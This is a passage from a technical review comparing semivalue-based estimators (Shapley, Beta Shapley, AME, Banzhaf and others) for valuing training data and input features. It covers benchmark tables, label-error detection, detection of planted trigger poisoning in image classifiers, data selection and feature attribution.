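Semivalues are linear in the utility, so the two parts add up to the value under U. The noise now depends only on how badly f fits. To keep the estimates unbiased, each f must be fitted on different sets from the ones used to correct it, so the method splits the sampled sets into ten parts and rotates which are used for fitting and which for correction. With a linear f and no splitting, the method for Shapley values is exactly Leverage SHAP.

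They compared these estimators on predictions from input features, using datasets with at least 30 features and 40 evaluations per feature. The table, calculated from their results, gives the root mean squared error relative to the norm of the true values.

| Estimator | Shapley | Beta(2, 2) | Beta with parameters 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree correction | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Linear correction | 1.8% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
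| Marginal contributions averaged by set size | 5.2% | 9.7% | 14% |
| Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley sampler | 8.0% | 12% | 27% |
| OFA | 25% | 24% | 69% |
| GELS | 50% | 43% | 38% |

Kwon and Zou's sampler becomes less accurate as the weights move away from the Shapley value's, as expected from its large multipliers. Averaging by set size first avoids these multipliers and reduces the error in every column. A few very poor results inflate OFA's 69 per cent, and the figure is 28 per cent when calculated from the median.

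OFA and GELS have the best theoretical rates for general semivalues but do worst here, contrary to Li and Yu's findings. One likely reason is the smaller budget. Another is that the rates describe how the number of evaluations grows with N, and with a few dozen players the noise from using raw scores may outweigh the benefit of reusing them.

In data valuation, estimators that reuse scores could regain their advantage over those that use differences between scores. Adding one of 50,000 training points usually changes the score less than changing the random seed does, so the difference between two scores is mostly training noise. Taking differences then helps little, while an estimator that reuses each score for every point can average that noise over thousands of models.

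The choice of test models probably also favors the tree correction. For the larger datasets, Witter and colleagues explained random forests, which are averages of decision trees, so that they could calculate the true values. Across all eight datasets in their Shapley comparison, including smaller ones with neural networks, the tree correction's mean squared error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. However, it needs enough samples to fit the trees and does worse than KernelSHAP at small budgets. Proxy SPEX, another method from 2025, fits trees but keeps only their most influential terms, and it beats KernelSHAP at up to five evaluations per player. Like the AME regression, it needs fewer samples but introduces some bias.

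Witter and colleagues did not include the AME estimator, but their correction would work with any linear f, including one fitted by LASSO. If the sampling design can draw every set, the correction would remove the bias from both LASSO's penalty and truncating p. However, their guarantee needs a number of evaluations proportional to N, so correcting all the values would give up the advantage of sparsity.

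### The estimators side by side

The evaluation counts below are for a fixed error and confidence and leave out constants. All the bounds on total error assume that scores lie in a limited range.

| Estimator | Target | Evaluations | Further assumptions | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Shapley | N² log N | none | total error |
| Group testing | Shapley | N (log N)² | none | total error |
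| Compressive sensing | Shapley | N log log N | few values far from the average | total error, plus a term for departures from sparsity |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP with pairing | Shapley | N (log N)³ | none | total error |
| Leverage SHAP | Shapley | N log N | none, but best for near-additive utilities | error of the regression fit |
| Maximum sample reuse | Banzhaf | N log N | none | total error |
| GELS | all semivalues | N log N for Beta(α, β) with α, β > 1; up to N (log N)³ if either is 1 | none | total error |
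| OFA | all semivalues | N log N for Beta(α, β) with α, β ≥ 1 | none | total error |
| Regression-adjusted sampling | all semivalues | N | a function f that fits well | squared error relative to the misfit of f |
| AME with LASSO | semivalues with finite v | k log N | k non-zero values, suitable penalty | total error |

Beta Shapley does not have a row because it is a target, and any of the general estimators can compute it.

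### Datamodels

Datamodels (Ilyas et al., 2022) are the method most similar to the AME. Both methods train models on random subsets and use a regression to predict the score for one test example from the points in each subset. But datamodels use subsets of one fixed size, such as half of the training data, while the AME varies the inclusion probability.

If every set has the same size s, the scores determine only the differences between coefficients, because adding the same number to all coefficients and subtracting s times that number from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. With unlimited data and no penalty, the coefficient of i minus that of j is the average effect of replacing j with i, which is the average of U(R with i) − U(R with j) over all sets R of s − 1 other points. In the three-player game with s = 2, replacing c with a raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7, so their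 coefficients differ by 0.1. With s = 1, they differ by 0.6.

Coin flips with a fixed p remove this ambiguity because the set size varies. Li and Yu cite a theorem that the regression coefficients then exactly equal what they call weighted Banzhaf values, which are the AME for that single p. In the exact regression over all sets, a LASSO penalty λ moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/(2p(1 − p)) and sets coefficients smaller than this in magnitude to zero, so one could estimate the values once and apply any penalty afterwards. With fewer models than points, the LASSO fit depends on the particular sample, and this dependence gives it its advantage over separate averages.

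Li and Yu also show that regressions with suitable weights on different set sizes reproduce the differences between points' semivalues. A single OFA sample can therefore replace a family of datamodels when only the order of the points matters, as in a search for the training examples most similar to a test image. As Li and Yu note, Ilyas and colleagues found that results depend on the choice of these weights.

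### Learning to predict the values

All the estimators above compute a player's value from the scores alone. Amortized estimation instead trains a neural network to predict the value from the player itself, for example from an image and its label. If similar players have similar values, each noisy estimate used in training also improves the predictions for other players.

Covert, Kim and colleagues show in *Stochastic Amortization* that the network can learn from very noisy estimates as long as they are unbiased. Suppose each estimate is the true value plus random noise with mean zero. The network's expected squared error on the noisy estimates is its error on the true values plus the variance of the noise. The network cannot affect that variance, so minimizing the error on the noisy estimates also minimizes the error on the true values. High variance slows training, but bias makes the network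 learn the wrong function.

By this argument, LASSO estimates of the AME are unsuitable training targets because the penalty biases them. The plain average of feature times score, without LASSO, would be suitable because it is unbiased for each point's AME up to a known factor. Samples of marginal contributions for Beta Shapley are also suitable. Covert and colleagues often found the approach about ten times faster than estimating each point separately, and for data valuation it was generally more efficient with more than about 1,000 points.

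FastSHAP, an earlier method for input features, trains a network directly on KernelSHAP's regression, and its predictions need a correction to add up to the right total. Zhang and colleagues' SimSHAP uses unbiased estimates as targets and doesn't need this correction.

Li and Yu tried a regression of this kind on 10,000 images of clothing, with the distributional version of the values and training sets of up to 1,000 images. They used 1,000 utility evaluations per image, for a total of ten million very short training runs. The network then ranked unseen images better than direct sampling did with 20,000 evaluations per image. But the networks they selected for ranking were poor at predicting the size of the values.

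A network of this kind can fail when a point's value depends on the rest of the dataset. In the three-player game, point b is worth less because a is present, which can't be inferred from b alone. The network can learn that images of a certain kind are common in its training set, but it can't easily detect one isolated duplicate.

### When sparsity is an advantage

Lin and colleagues' budget formula, 16 · k · log₂N, allows a rough comparison with methods whose computation grows in proportion to N. The constant 16 comes from their tests on detecting corrupted images, so it may be too low for estimating values accurately.

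| Players N | Largest k for a budget of one evaluation per player | Largest k for 40 evaluations per player |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 250 |
| 50,000 | 200 | 8,000 |

With 50,000 training points and a deep network, methods that need several runs per point are impractical, but the AME regression can work if at most a few hundred points are responsible for the prediction. With 100 players and a fast utility, 40 evaluations per player are only 4,000 in total. LASSO could need fewer if fewer than 37 players matter, but it would still be biased. A regression-adjusted estimate needs no assumption about how many players matter. With about 15 players or fewer, there are at most 32,768 sets, so one can calculate the exact values if each evaluation is a forward pass.

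The advantage disappears at any N when the values are dense, because k log N exceeds N once k is a large fraction of the players. The other methods still need too many runs to be practical, however. If N players share a total of one equally, the norm of their values is 1/√N. The total error of the plain AME average, without LASSO, is at most √(vN/M) after M runs, so bringing this bound below the norm takes more than vN² runs. With 50,000 points, that is over ten billion runs, even with Lin and colleagues' grid.

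The number of runs needed also depends on how error is measured. Rates proportional to N apply to the total error. To limit only the largest single error, the plain AME average needs a number of runs that grows like log N, even without sparsity. For scores between 0 and 1 and the grid from 0.2 to 0.8, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, shows that about 73,000 runs keep all 50,000 errors below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. That is accurate enough to find one example that changes a prediction by 0.3, but not to identify 50 examples with an effect of 0.02 each. Keeping every error below 0.01 would take 7.3 million runs.

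## How well do the scores work on training data?

Most people who estimate the value of training data want to find wrong labels, choose a smaller training set, or trace a bad prediction to the examples that caused it, and they don't need exact Shapley values to do so. Kwon and Zou tested Beta Shapley on the first two tasks, with simple models and small datasets. Lin and colleagues tested the AME on the third, with deep networks and up to about 1.2 million training examples.

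### Beta Shapley on 15 datasets

Kwon and Zou used one simulated and 14 real classification datasets. From each they took 200 points to value, 200 to measure the utility and 1,000 for the final test, and they flipped 10 per cent of the labels in the first two groups. The model was a logistic regression, and they repeated each experiment 50 times. A pretrained network first turned each image into 32 numbers, so they did not have to retrain a deep network.

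To find the flipped labels, they sorted the values into two clusters and flagged every point at or below the mean of the lower cluster. They scored this with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled points that are flagged). In the second test, they trained on only 50 of the 200 points, drawn with probabilities proportional to their values, with negative values counted as zero. They weighted each drawn point by the inverse of its value to correct for the unequal sampling.

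| Rule | Mean F1 for flipped labels | Mean accuracy after training on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to sets of one other point | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Beta(1, 1), Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| KNN Shapley | 0.409 | 0.735 |
| Random choice | | 0.722 |

Leave-one-out does slightly worse here than flagging all 200 points, with an F1 of 0.178 against 0.182. With 200 validation points, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, and removing one training point probably changes it by one step or not at all.

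Beta(16, 1) has a higher F1 than Data Shapley on 13 datasets, ties on CIFAR-10 and loses on one. Fraud and Apsfail account for almost half of the total gain, and the median gain is only 0.024. On MNIST and Vehicle, the difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. Putting all the weight on sets with only one other point brings the average F1 back down, because training often fails on so few examples.

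KNN Shapley, which Jia and colleagues developed, comes within 0.002 of Data Shapley's F1. It uses a formula to compute the exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, without training any models. For finding wrong labels in data like these, it reduces computation far more than changing the weights does.

Real labelling errors are harder to find than random flips. Kwon and Zou also searched for errors in the CIFAR-100 test images, about 5.85 per cent of which are mislabelled, according to an earlier estimate. Beta(16, 1) had the best mean F1 across the ten most easily confused pairs of classes, at only 0.225. On the three pairs with the most errors, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.273 for a specialised label-cleaning method.

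In the subsampling test, the gain over random choice partly comes from leaving out mislabeled points, which tend to have low or negative values. The gain also varies by dataset. On the Wind dataset, Data Shapley reached 0.796, slightly below the 0.800 for random choice.

Data Shapley did best at only one task, removing the lowest-valued points first. This test starts with all 200 points and measures accuracy over the first 100 removals, so it depends on how much each point contributes when added to 100 to 199 others. The Shapley value puts half of its weight on those sizes, while Beta(16, 1) puts almost none there. Kwon and Zou give the same explanation in general terms. Leave-one-out measures only a point's contribution to the largest set, so it should predict the first removal best, but its values are too noisy.

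The opposite test starts with 10 random points and adds the highest-valued ones first. Beta(16, 1) raised accuracy fastest. Its sets average about 12 points, close to the 10 this test begins with.

### Poisoned training data

Lin and colleagues planted harmful examples in the training data and then tried to find them, so they could check the results against a known answer. In most of their tests, each poisoned example combines a trigger, such as a small red square in an image, with a label the attacker chose. The trained model then gives that label to any test image with the square. The utility is the model's score for the attacker's label on one such test input.

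The number of training runs is c · k · log₂N, with c between 8 and 48. In the table, "fine-tuned" means that each run started from the model trained on all the data.

| Test | Players N | Poisoned k | Model | Training runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs (CIFAR-10) | 4,960 images | 10 | VGG-11, last layer only | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-50 | 50,000 images | 50 | ResNet9 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
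| CIFAR10-50, fine-tuned | 50,000 images | 50 | ResNet9 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR10-20 | 49,970 images | 20 | ResNet9 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR10-20, fine-tuned | 49,970 images | 20 | ResNet9 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 3,578 writers | 10 | small image network | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5,025 web sources | 5 | ResNet50 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
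| Amazon reviews, fine-tuned | 1,000 groups of reviewers | 11 | recurrent network | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Nearly everything the method selects is poisoned, but it can miss up to half of the poisoned data. The cautious penalty and the knockoff filter are meant to keep clean data out of the selection, even if that means missing some poison. The precision figures leave out test inputs for which the method selected nothing.

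Fine-tuning is faster than training from scratch and sometimes gives better results. With 12,500 runs on CIFAR10-50, fine-tuning found 77.6 per cent of the poisoned images, compared with 54.4 per cent for training from scratch. This attack is easiest to detect with small training sets, and the fine-tuning design includes more of them. With only 20 poisoned images, the extra noise from fine-tuning outweighed this advantage.

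Recall also depends on the range of inclusion probabilities. When Lin and colleagues fixed p at 0.5 on EMNIST and kept the number of runs the same, recall fell from 78.9 to 7.8 per cent. A random half of the data usually contains enough poison for the attack to succeed, so adding one more poisoned writer makes no difference to the outcome.

Other methods had more trouble with small attacks. Influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects from gradients, placed only 2 of the 20 poisoned images among their top 190. SCAn, a detector that looks for unusual clusters, found all the poison on EMNIST and ImageNet without false alarms, but did badly on both CIFAR-10 tests, which had at most 50 poisoned images. It also could not tell attacks apart. When Lin and colleagues planted three attacks of 20 images each, SCAn put nearly all 60 into one group with many clean images. The AME regression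 identified the attack behind each test input, with 96 to 97 per cent precision and 66 to 90 per cent recall.

### Why planted poison suits a sparse method

A trigger attack comes close to the sparse setting that LASSO assumes. Clean images don't contain the red square, so they do little to raise the score of the attacker's label on a test image that has it. A few poisoned examples account for almost all of the score's rise from zero to one. With five poisoned sources, each has an average effect of about 0.2, which is easy to distinguish from noise.

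Ordinary predictions are harder to explain, because k is unknown and hundreds of training examples may be responsible. Lin and colleagues tried the method on about 10,000 unpoisoned images from ten ImageNet classes. They guessed k = 20, trained about 2,700 models and explained 40 correct and 40 wrong predictions. Many of the selected training images resembled the test image in colour or blur, and some showed the same place. In their retraining test on clean CIFAR-10 images, removing the selected training images lowered the model's confidence, but removing random images of the same class did not. The selected images therefore mattered in that test, but the test does not show how many other influential images the method missed, because nobody knows which images were influential.

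### A benchmark that includes both methods

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven valuation methods on nine datasets, using logistic regression and valuing 1,000 training points from each dataset. The tests corrupted 5 to 20 per cent of the points, and each was repeated 50 times. Two of the paper's four authors, Kwon and Zou, also proposed Beta Shapley, so the benchmark is independent evidence about the AME but not about Beta Shapley.

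The table gives their ratings relative to random scores.

| Task | Data Shapley | Beta Shapley | AME | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find flipped labels | better | better | no better | no better | no better |
| Find noisy inputs | better | better | no better | no better | no better |
| Remove highest-valued points first | much better | much better | much better | better | better |
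| Add lowest-valued points first | much better | much better | better | better | better |

This test removes the most valuable points first, the opposite order from Kwon and Zou's removal test, so a good method makes accuracy fall quickly. The two tests therefore measure different abilities, and Data Shapley's win in the earlier one does not conflict with the AME's strong result here.

Beta Shapley has the same rating as Data Shapley in all four tasks. Because the ratings have only three levels, they could miss a small difference, but they don't suggest that changing the weights makes a large difference.

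The AME found the most helpful points but missed the mislabelled ones. Jiang and colleagues link this pattern to LASSO, and it is unsurprising given how many points are influential. With 1,000 points, of which 5 to 20 per cent have wrong labels, the number of influential points, k, is at least 50 to 200. At c = 16, the budget formula gives about 8,000 to 32,000 training runs, but the benchmark used only 1,000 for the AME. With so few runs, LASSO probably set the small negative values of many mislabelled points to zero, making them indistinguishable from unimportant clean points.

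The methods did not train equal numbers of models either. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley used at least 300 permutations by default, which requires at least 3,000 training runs even if every permutation stops as early as the rule allows. The AME was tested with 1,000 models, and its detection might improve with more.

Data-OOB, a later proposal by Kwon and Zou, was the best at finding wrong labels, ahead of both Beta Shapley and the AME. It trains many models on random samples and checks how well the models that did not see a point predict its label. With 20 per cent of labels flipped on one dataset, MiniBooNE, its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for KNN Shapley and 0.29 for random scores. It used 1,000 models, as many as the AME. But it often did worse than random in the removal test, because a point with a correct label isn't necessarily helpful.

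### Rankings that change with seeds, metrics and weights

Wang and Jia computed Shapley rankings in five CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in the training seed, and the rankings were almost unrelated. They recommend the Banzhaf value instead, and prove that among all semivalues it tolerates the most noise in the utility before two points swap ranks. They also report that it beat other semivalues at finding wrong labels.

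A score can tolerate noise and still not be useful. The Banzhaf value is the AME with p fixed at 0.5, and at that setting the AME found only 7.8 per cent of the poisoned writers. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the Banzhaf value found flipped labels no better than random scores did.

Seed noise remains a problem for Beta Shapley on deep networks. Kwon and Zou tested logistic regression and support vector machines, whose training has a single best solution, so we can't tell from their results whether small sets keep their advantage when training is random. The AME regression averages over seeds, and its high precision on deep networks is direct evidence that this averaging works when the effects are large.

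The choice of metric can also change the order of the training points. Suppose point x raises accuracy on cats by 0.03 and lowers accuracy on dogs by 0.01, while point y raises both by 0.01. If 60 per cent of the test images are cats and the rest are dogs, x has a value of 0.014 and y has a value of 0.010. If only 40 per cent are cats, x falls to 0.006 and y stays at 0.010, so y ranks above x. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* extends this idea to a family of classification metrics. It represents each training point as a point in a plane and each metric as a direction, and the metric ranks the points by their order along that direction.

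One reply is that the values should depend on the metric, since a training point may well be worth more to someone who classifies cats than to someone with a different task. Linearity also makes this dependence easy to check, because the same trained models can be used to compute values for each class and see which rankings stay the same when the class mix changes. The problem is more serious when nobody has a good reason to prefer one metric.

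*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* examines this last case and shows that someone who controls the details of the utility can choose reasonable-looking settings that favour particular points. Fixing the utility before anyone sees the values would prevent the most obvious manipulation, but it would not show that the chosen utility was the right one. This matters less for debugging, because one can test a suspected example by removing it and retraining.

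Data owners can also manipulate the values. Jiang and colleagues warn that sellers might duplicate their data and that most valuation methods are not designed for this. In the three-player game with near-duplicates a and b, suppose the owner of a submits an exact copy of it as a fourth player.

| Rule | Owner of a, before and after copying | b, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.43 |
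| Shapley | 0.35 → 0.43 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.10 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.10 |

Copying a data point increases its owner's total credit under the Shapley value, and increases it much more under Beta(4, 1). Beta(4, 1) gives more weight to small sets, which often contain neither the original nor the copy, so each receives credit as if the other did not exist. The weights that help find wrong labels are therefore a poor choice for paying data owners.

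### Choosing data to train on

A common way to choose m training points is to take the m with the highest values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows that, without assumptions about the utility function, this may do no better than choosing at random.

Even the three-player game has this problem. If c adds 0.25 to every set, as in the earlier variant, the Shapley values of a, b and c are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.25. Selecting the two highest-valued points gives a and b, which together score 0.7. Either of the other pairs scores 0.85, so a random pair scores 0.8 on average. Selecting by Shapley value is worse than random here because a and b duplicate each other, and a single number per point can't show that. Beta(4, 1) picks the same pair.

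In general, Shapley values don't determine which subset of the data is best. With n points and U(∅) = 0, a utility consists of 2ⁿ − 1 scores, which the Shapley value reduces to n numbers, so infinitely many utilities with different best subsets share the same values. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* uses this argument but adds that real machine learning utilities aren't arbitrary. If some of the data is corrupted, the corrupted points are harmful in most sets, and low values identify them reliably. Kwon and Zou's subsampling test is a favourable case of this kind because 10 per cent of the labels are flipped.

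The same paper proposes a method called NASH to repair the selection step. It calculates a separate Shapley value of each training point for each validation example, which requires no additional training because every model already makes a prediction for each example. Call the sum of the selected points' values for validation example v its total T(v). NASH then adds points one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

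Σᵥ −exp(−λT(v)),

where λ sets how quickly the benefit levels off. If the selected points already support a correct prediction for v, another point that helps with v adds little. In the example above, if a and b help with the same validation examples and c with different ones, NASH can recognise that a and c are the better pair.

On three datasets with logistic regression and no added noise, NASH beat both random selection and selection by ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size tested. It kept its lead over Data Shapley when the researchers added wrong labels, although Data Shapley also improved. They found that Beta(4, 1) can have an advantage when the selected subset is very small, which agrees with Kwon and Zou's point-addition test. These results come from the researchers who proposed NASH, so independent tests would be useful, but the diagnosis does not depend on these results. Much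 of the weakness comes from adding up the values, so estimating the same values more accurately can't correct it.

### Language models

Neither Kwon and Zou nor Lin and colleagues tested a large language model. Lin and colleagues came closest with their recurrent network, which classified book reviews as positive or negative. Jiang and colleagues included two text collections, but they used a fixed language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into a list of numbers and retrained only a small classifier on those numbers.

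Computation is the main obstacle. The AME could treat each website or book as a player. If five of 1,000 sources matter, the formula at c = 16 gives about 800 training runs. That may be practical for briefly fine-tuning a small model, but not for pretraining a large one.

Researchers who calculate Shapley values for language models therefore replace the training runs with an approximation. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* reports tests with BERT and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on film reviews, paraphrases and textual entailment. It calculates the values with FreeShap, which approximates the fine-tuned model with a much faster kernel method. Any error in this approximation carries over to the values. Data Shapley did relatively well on two of the tasks, probably because their data varied in quality, and NASH improved the selection further.

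For pretraining, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) proposed a different approach in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. They treat each training step as a small game whose players are the examples in the current batch. The utility of a subset is the drop in validation loss if the step had used only that subset. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i, h the gradient of the validation loss and η the step size. To a first approximation, the drop for a subset S is

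η · Σᵢ∈S h·gᵢ,

which is a sum of separate effects. The Shapley value of example i for this step is therefore exactly η h·gᵢ, and adding these numbers over all steps gives its total value. An example receives credit when its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the validation loss. With an efficient way to calculate the products, the first-order version adds little time to ordinary training, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues applied the method to the pretraining of GPT-2.

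These values are narrower in scope than Data Shapley's. They measure how an example contributed during one particular training run, not what would have happened if the model had never seen it. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each gradient using earlier ones, so the total effect is no longer the sum of the individual examples' effects.

Beta Shapley would give the same scores as the Shapley value in the first-order version, because all semivalues agree when the utility is a sum of separate effects. A second-order version adds a term for each pair of examples in the batch, so the weights would matter. The Shapley value gives each example half of every pair's joint effect, but Beta(16, 1) would give it only one seventeenth, which is the chance that the other example is already in the random set.

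## Do the methods help with input features?

Estimation is easier when the players are the features of one input, because each utility evaluation takes forward passes instead of a training run and there are usually fewer players. A table of loan applications may have ten to a hundred columns, while a training set has thousands of examples. Choosing what to put in place of an absent feature is the harder problem.

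### Filling in an absent feature

Merrick and Taly (2019) show how much this decision matters with a small example in *The Explanation Game*. A moving company's model makes hiring recommendations based on two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant is male and whether they lift well. In the data, 50 per cent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and 10 per cent are neither male nor good lifters. The model outputs 1 for every man and 0 for everyone else, so it ignores lifting. The table shows attributions for its output of 1 for a man who lifts well.

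| Source of the missing values | U(∅) | U(male) | U(lifts well) | U(both) | Value of "male" | Value of "lifts well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: applicants who share the known features | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Marginal: all applicants | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Uniform: every value equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Baseline: one applicant who is neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

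These are exact Shapley values, so a better estimator would not change them. Changing the weights would not help either. With conditional replacement, each feature adds 0.1 to the empty set and nothing once the other feature is included, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Every semivalue therefore gives the two features equal scores, although the model uses only one of them.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in their diabetes study. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but conditional replacement also gave non-zero values to the other seven. If a little noise makes every number in the table unique, any single feature identifies the patient. The first feature in any order then receives all the credit, and all ten get equal values.

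Marginal replacement has a different weakness. To compute U(lifts well), it runs the model on good lifters who are not male, and the data contain no such applicants. Baseline and marginal replacement are suited to finding out which features the model uses, such as when checking for discrimination. Conditional replacement is easier to defend for finding out which facts about the applicant predict the model's output.

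Marginal replacement averages over many reference inputs, and Merrick and Taly point out that software often uses a small sample of them without reporting the resulting uncertainty. They propose calculating separate Shapley values for each reference input, averaging them, and deriving a confidence interval from their spread. This works because the Shapley value is linear in the utility. Beta Shapley and the AME are also linear, so it would work for them too. Conditional replacement doesn't split into a separate calculation for each reference input, and it needs a model of how the features vary together.

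### How WeightedSHAP chooses its weights

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, apply Beta weights to input features. They use conditional replacement and train a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict the model's expected output from any subset of the features. For each input, the method then takes three steps:

1. For each feature i, add the other features one at a time in random order, and record how much i would contribute at each set size. Repeat this and keep a separate average for each size.
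2. Combine these averages using twelve sets of weights: all the weight on the empty set, all on the largest set, and ten Beta pairs from Beta(16, 1) to Beta(1, 32), including the Shapley value. (The paper gives the number as 13 but lists 12.)
3. Rank the features by absolute score under each set of weights, and keep the weights whose ranking recovers the prediction fastest.

To measure recovery, Kwon and Zou reveal the features in ranked order. After each one, they record the gap between the full prediction and the expected prediction given the features revealed so far. The sum of these gaps is the recovery error.

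WeightedSHAP does not save evaluations. With N features, one round of step 1 takes about 2N² evaluations to produce N² marginal contributions, or about two per contribution, while permutation sampling needs about one. Trying out the weights adds little time. On a fraud dataset, estimating the contributions took 20.7 seconds per input and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds.

Kwon and Zou found that small sets are most informative for finding wrong labels, but that large sets can be more informative for features. A model with two features shows why. Its prediction is 1.5x₁ + x₂, and the features each have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.6. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5. Someone who knows only x₁ expects 2.1, an error of 2.6, while someone who knows only x₂ expects −3.8, an error of 3.3. The recovery criterion therefore ranks x₁ first.

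| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the empty set | 2.10 | −3.80 | −1.70 |
| Shapley | 2.70 | −3.20 | −0.50 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 3.06 | −2.84 | 0.22 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.30 | −2.60 | 0.70 |

The Shapley value ranks x₂ first, while Beta(1, 4) and leave-one-out rank x₁ first. With two features, leave-one-out always gives the best order by this criterion, because the error after revealing one feature equals the other's leave-one-out contribution.

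With more features, leave-one-out is no longer always best, and it is hard to estimate. Kwon and Zou simulated a linear model with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. WeightedSHAP had the lowest recovery error, at 0.77, compared with 1.49 for leave-one-out and 1.65 for the Shapley value. But the Shapley value, which uses equal weights, had the lowest error in estimating its own target, at 6.16, compared with 7.90 for WeightedSHAP and 9.23 for leave-one-out.

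The main tests used gradient-boosted decision trees on four regression and eight classification datasets. Kwon and Zou tripled the number of features in the real datasets by adding artificial ones that correlated with the originals but had no direct link to the outcome. WeightedSHAP's rankings recovered the model's predictions with fewer features than Shapley rankings did. With few features, they also often gave more accurate predictions of the true outcomes. On the airfoil dataset, which had 15 features after the additions, WeightedSHAP's top ten gave a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley ranking never reached.

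### Is the comparison circular?

The better recovery was guaranteed, as Kwon and Zou acknowledge, because the Shapley value is one of the twelve candidates and WeightedSHAP picks the best candidate for each input by the same criterion used in the comparison.

Picking the best candidate for each input can also make the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose two rules each have a recovery error of 1 or 2, decided by independent coin flips. Both rules average 1.5, but choosing the lower error for each input gives an average of 1.25. The fall from 1.49 to 0.77 in the simulation may come partly from this selection.

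Optimizing this criterion is still fair, because users can compute it without labels for the input they want to explain. If they want a short list of features that reproduces one prediction, it makes sense to optimize for that directly. But then WeightedSHAP should also be compared with a simple greedy search, which repeatedly adds the feature that most reduces the remaining error. With 15 features, this search takes 120 evaluations, compared with about 450 for a single round of WeightedSHAP's sampling. Kwon and Zou compared their method only with the Shapley value and one other importance score, so it is unclear whether semivalues are necessary for this task.

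The results for true outcomes are stronger evidence, because the weights are chosen without using those outcomes. They are still not fully independent of that choice, since a ranking that quickly recovers an accurate model's predictions will usually recover its accuracy too. A cleaner test would be to choose one set of weights on some inputs and evaluate it on others with a different criterion. Fixed weights would also make scores comparable between inputs. Now, one applicant's income may receive a Beta(16, 1) score and another's a leave-one-out score.

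### Scores that add up to the prediction

Giving up efficiency is a bigger loss for input features than for ranking training data. Someone refused a loan may want to know how much each fact lowered their score compared with the average applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the attribution problem, because the task is to divide the whole difference between two predictions. Kwon and Zou repeat their own argument that only the order matters, so rescaling does no harm.

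In the two-feature example, multiplying the Beta(1, 4) scores by a positive constant can't fix their total, because they add up to 0.22 while the prediction is 0.5 below average. Subtracting 0.36 from each score fixes the total, but it gives 2.70 and −3.20, which are the Shapley values, so it also restores the ranking that the new weights were supposed to correct. With two features, fixing the total by an equal shift always gives the Shapley values, because the difference between the two scores is the same under every semivalue.

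Some methods give up the efficiency axiom for speed. *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022) presents a fast, exact algorithm for computing the Banzhaf values of features in tree ensembles, and reports that the resulting attributions are similar to Shapley values.

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, keep efficiency and give up other properties of the Shapley value. Their rule averages each feature's marginal contributions to the empty set and to the set of all other features. This average is a semivalue. The rule then divides the difference between the correct total and the sum of these averages equally among the features with at least one non-zero contribution, so an unused feature still scores zero.

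The rule needs 2N + 2 evaluations, or 34 for 16 features, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values. Hiraki and colleagues prove that with four or more features, it is the only rule that satisfies five axioms: efficiency, a zero score for null players, an equal split of interactions between two features, a consistency condition on score differences, and a limit of 2N + 2 on the number of sets the scores can depend on.

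When a utility contains no interactions among three or more players, ESENSC gives exactly the Shapley values. In the three-player game with near-duplicates a and b, for example, player a receives the average of 0.6 and 0.1, which is the correct 0.35. But ESENSC can be far off when a feature matters only in medium-sized sets. Suppose the score is 1 if at least two of three features are present, and a fourth feature adds 0.1 to every set. The first three features add nothing to the empty set or to the set of all others, so ESENSC gives them zero and the fourth feature 1.1. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each, and the fourth feature's is 0.1. Without the fourth feature, ESENSC is undefined.

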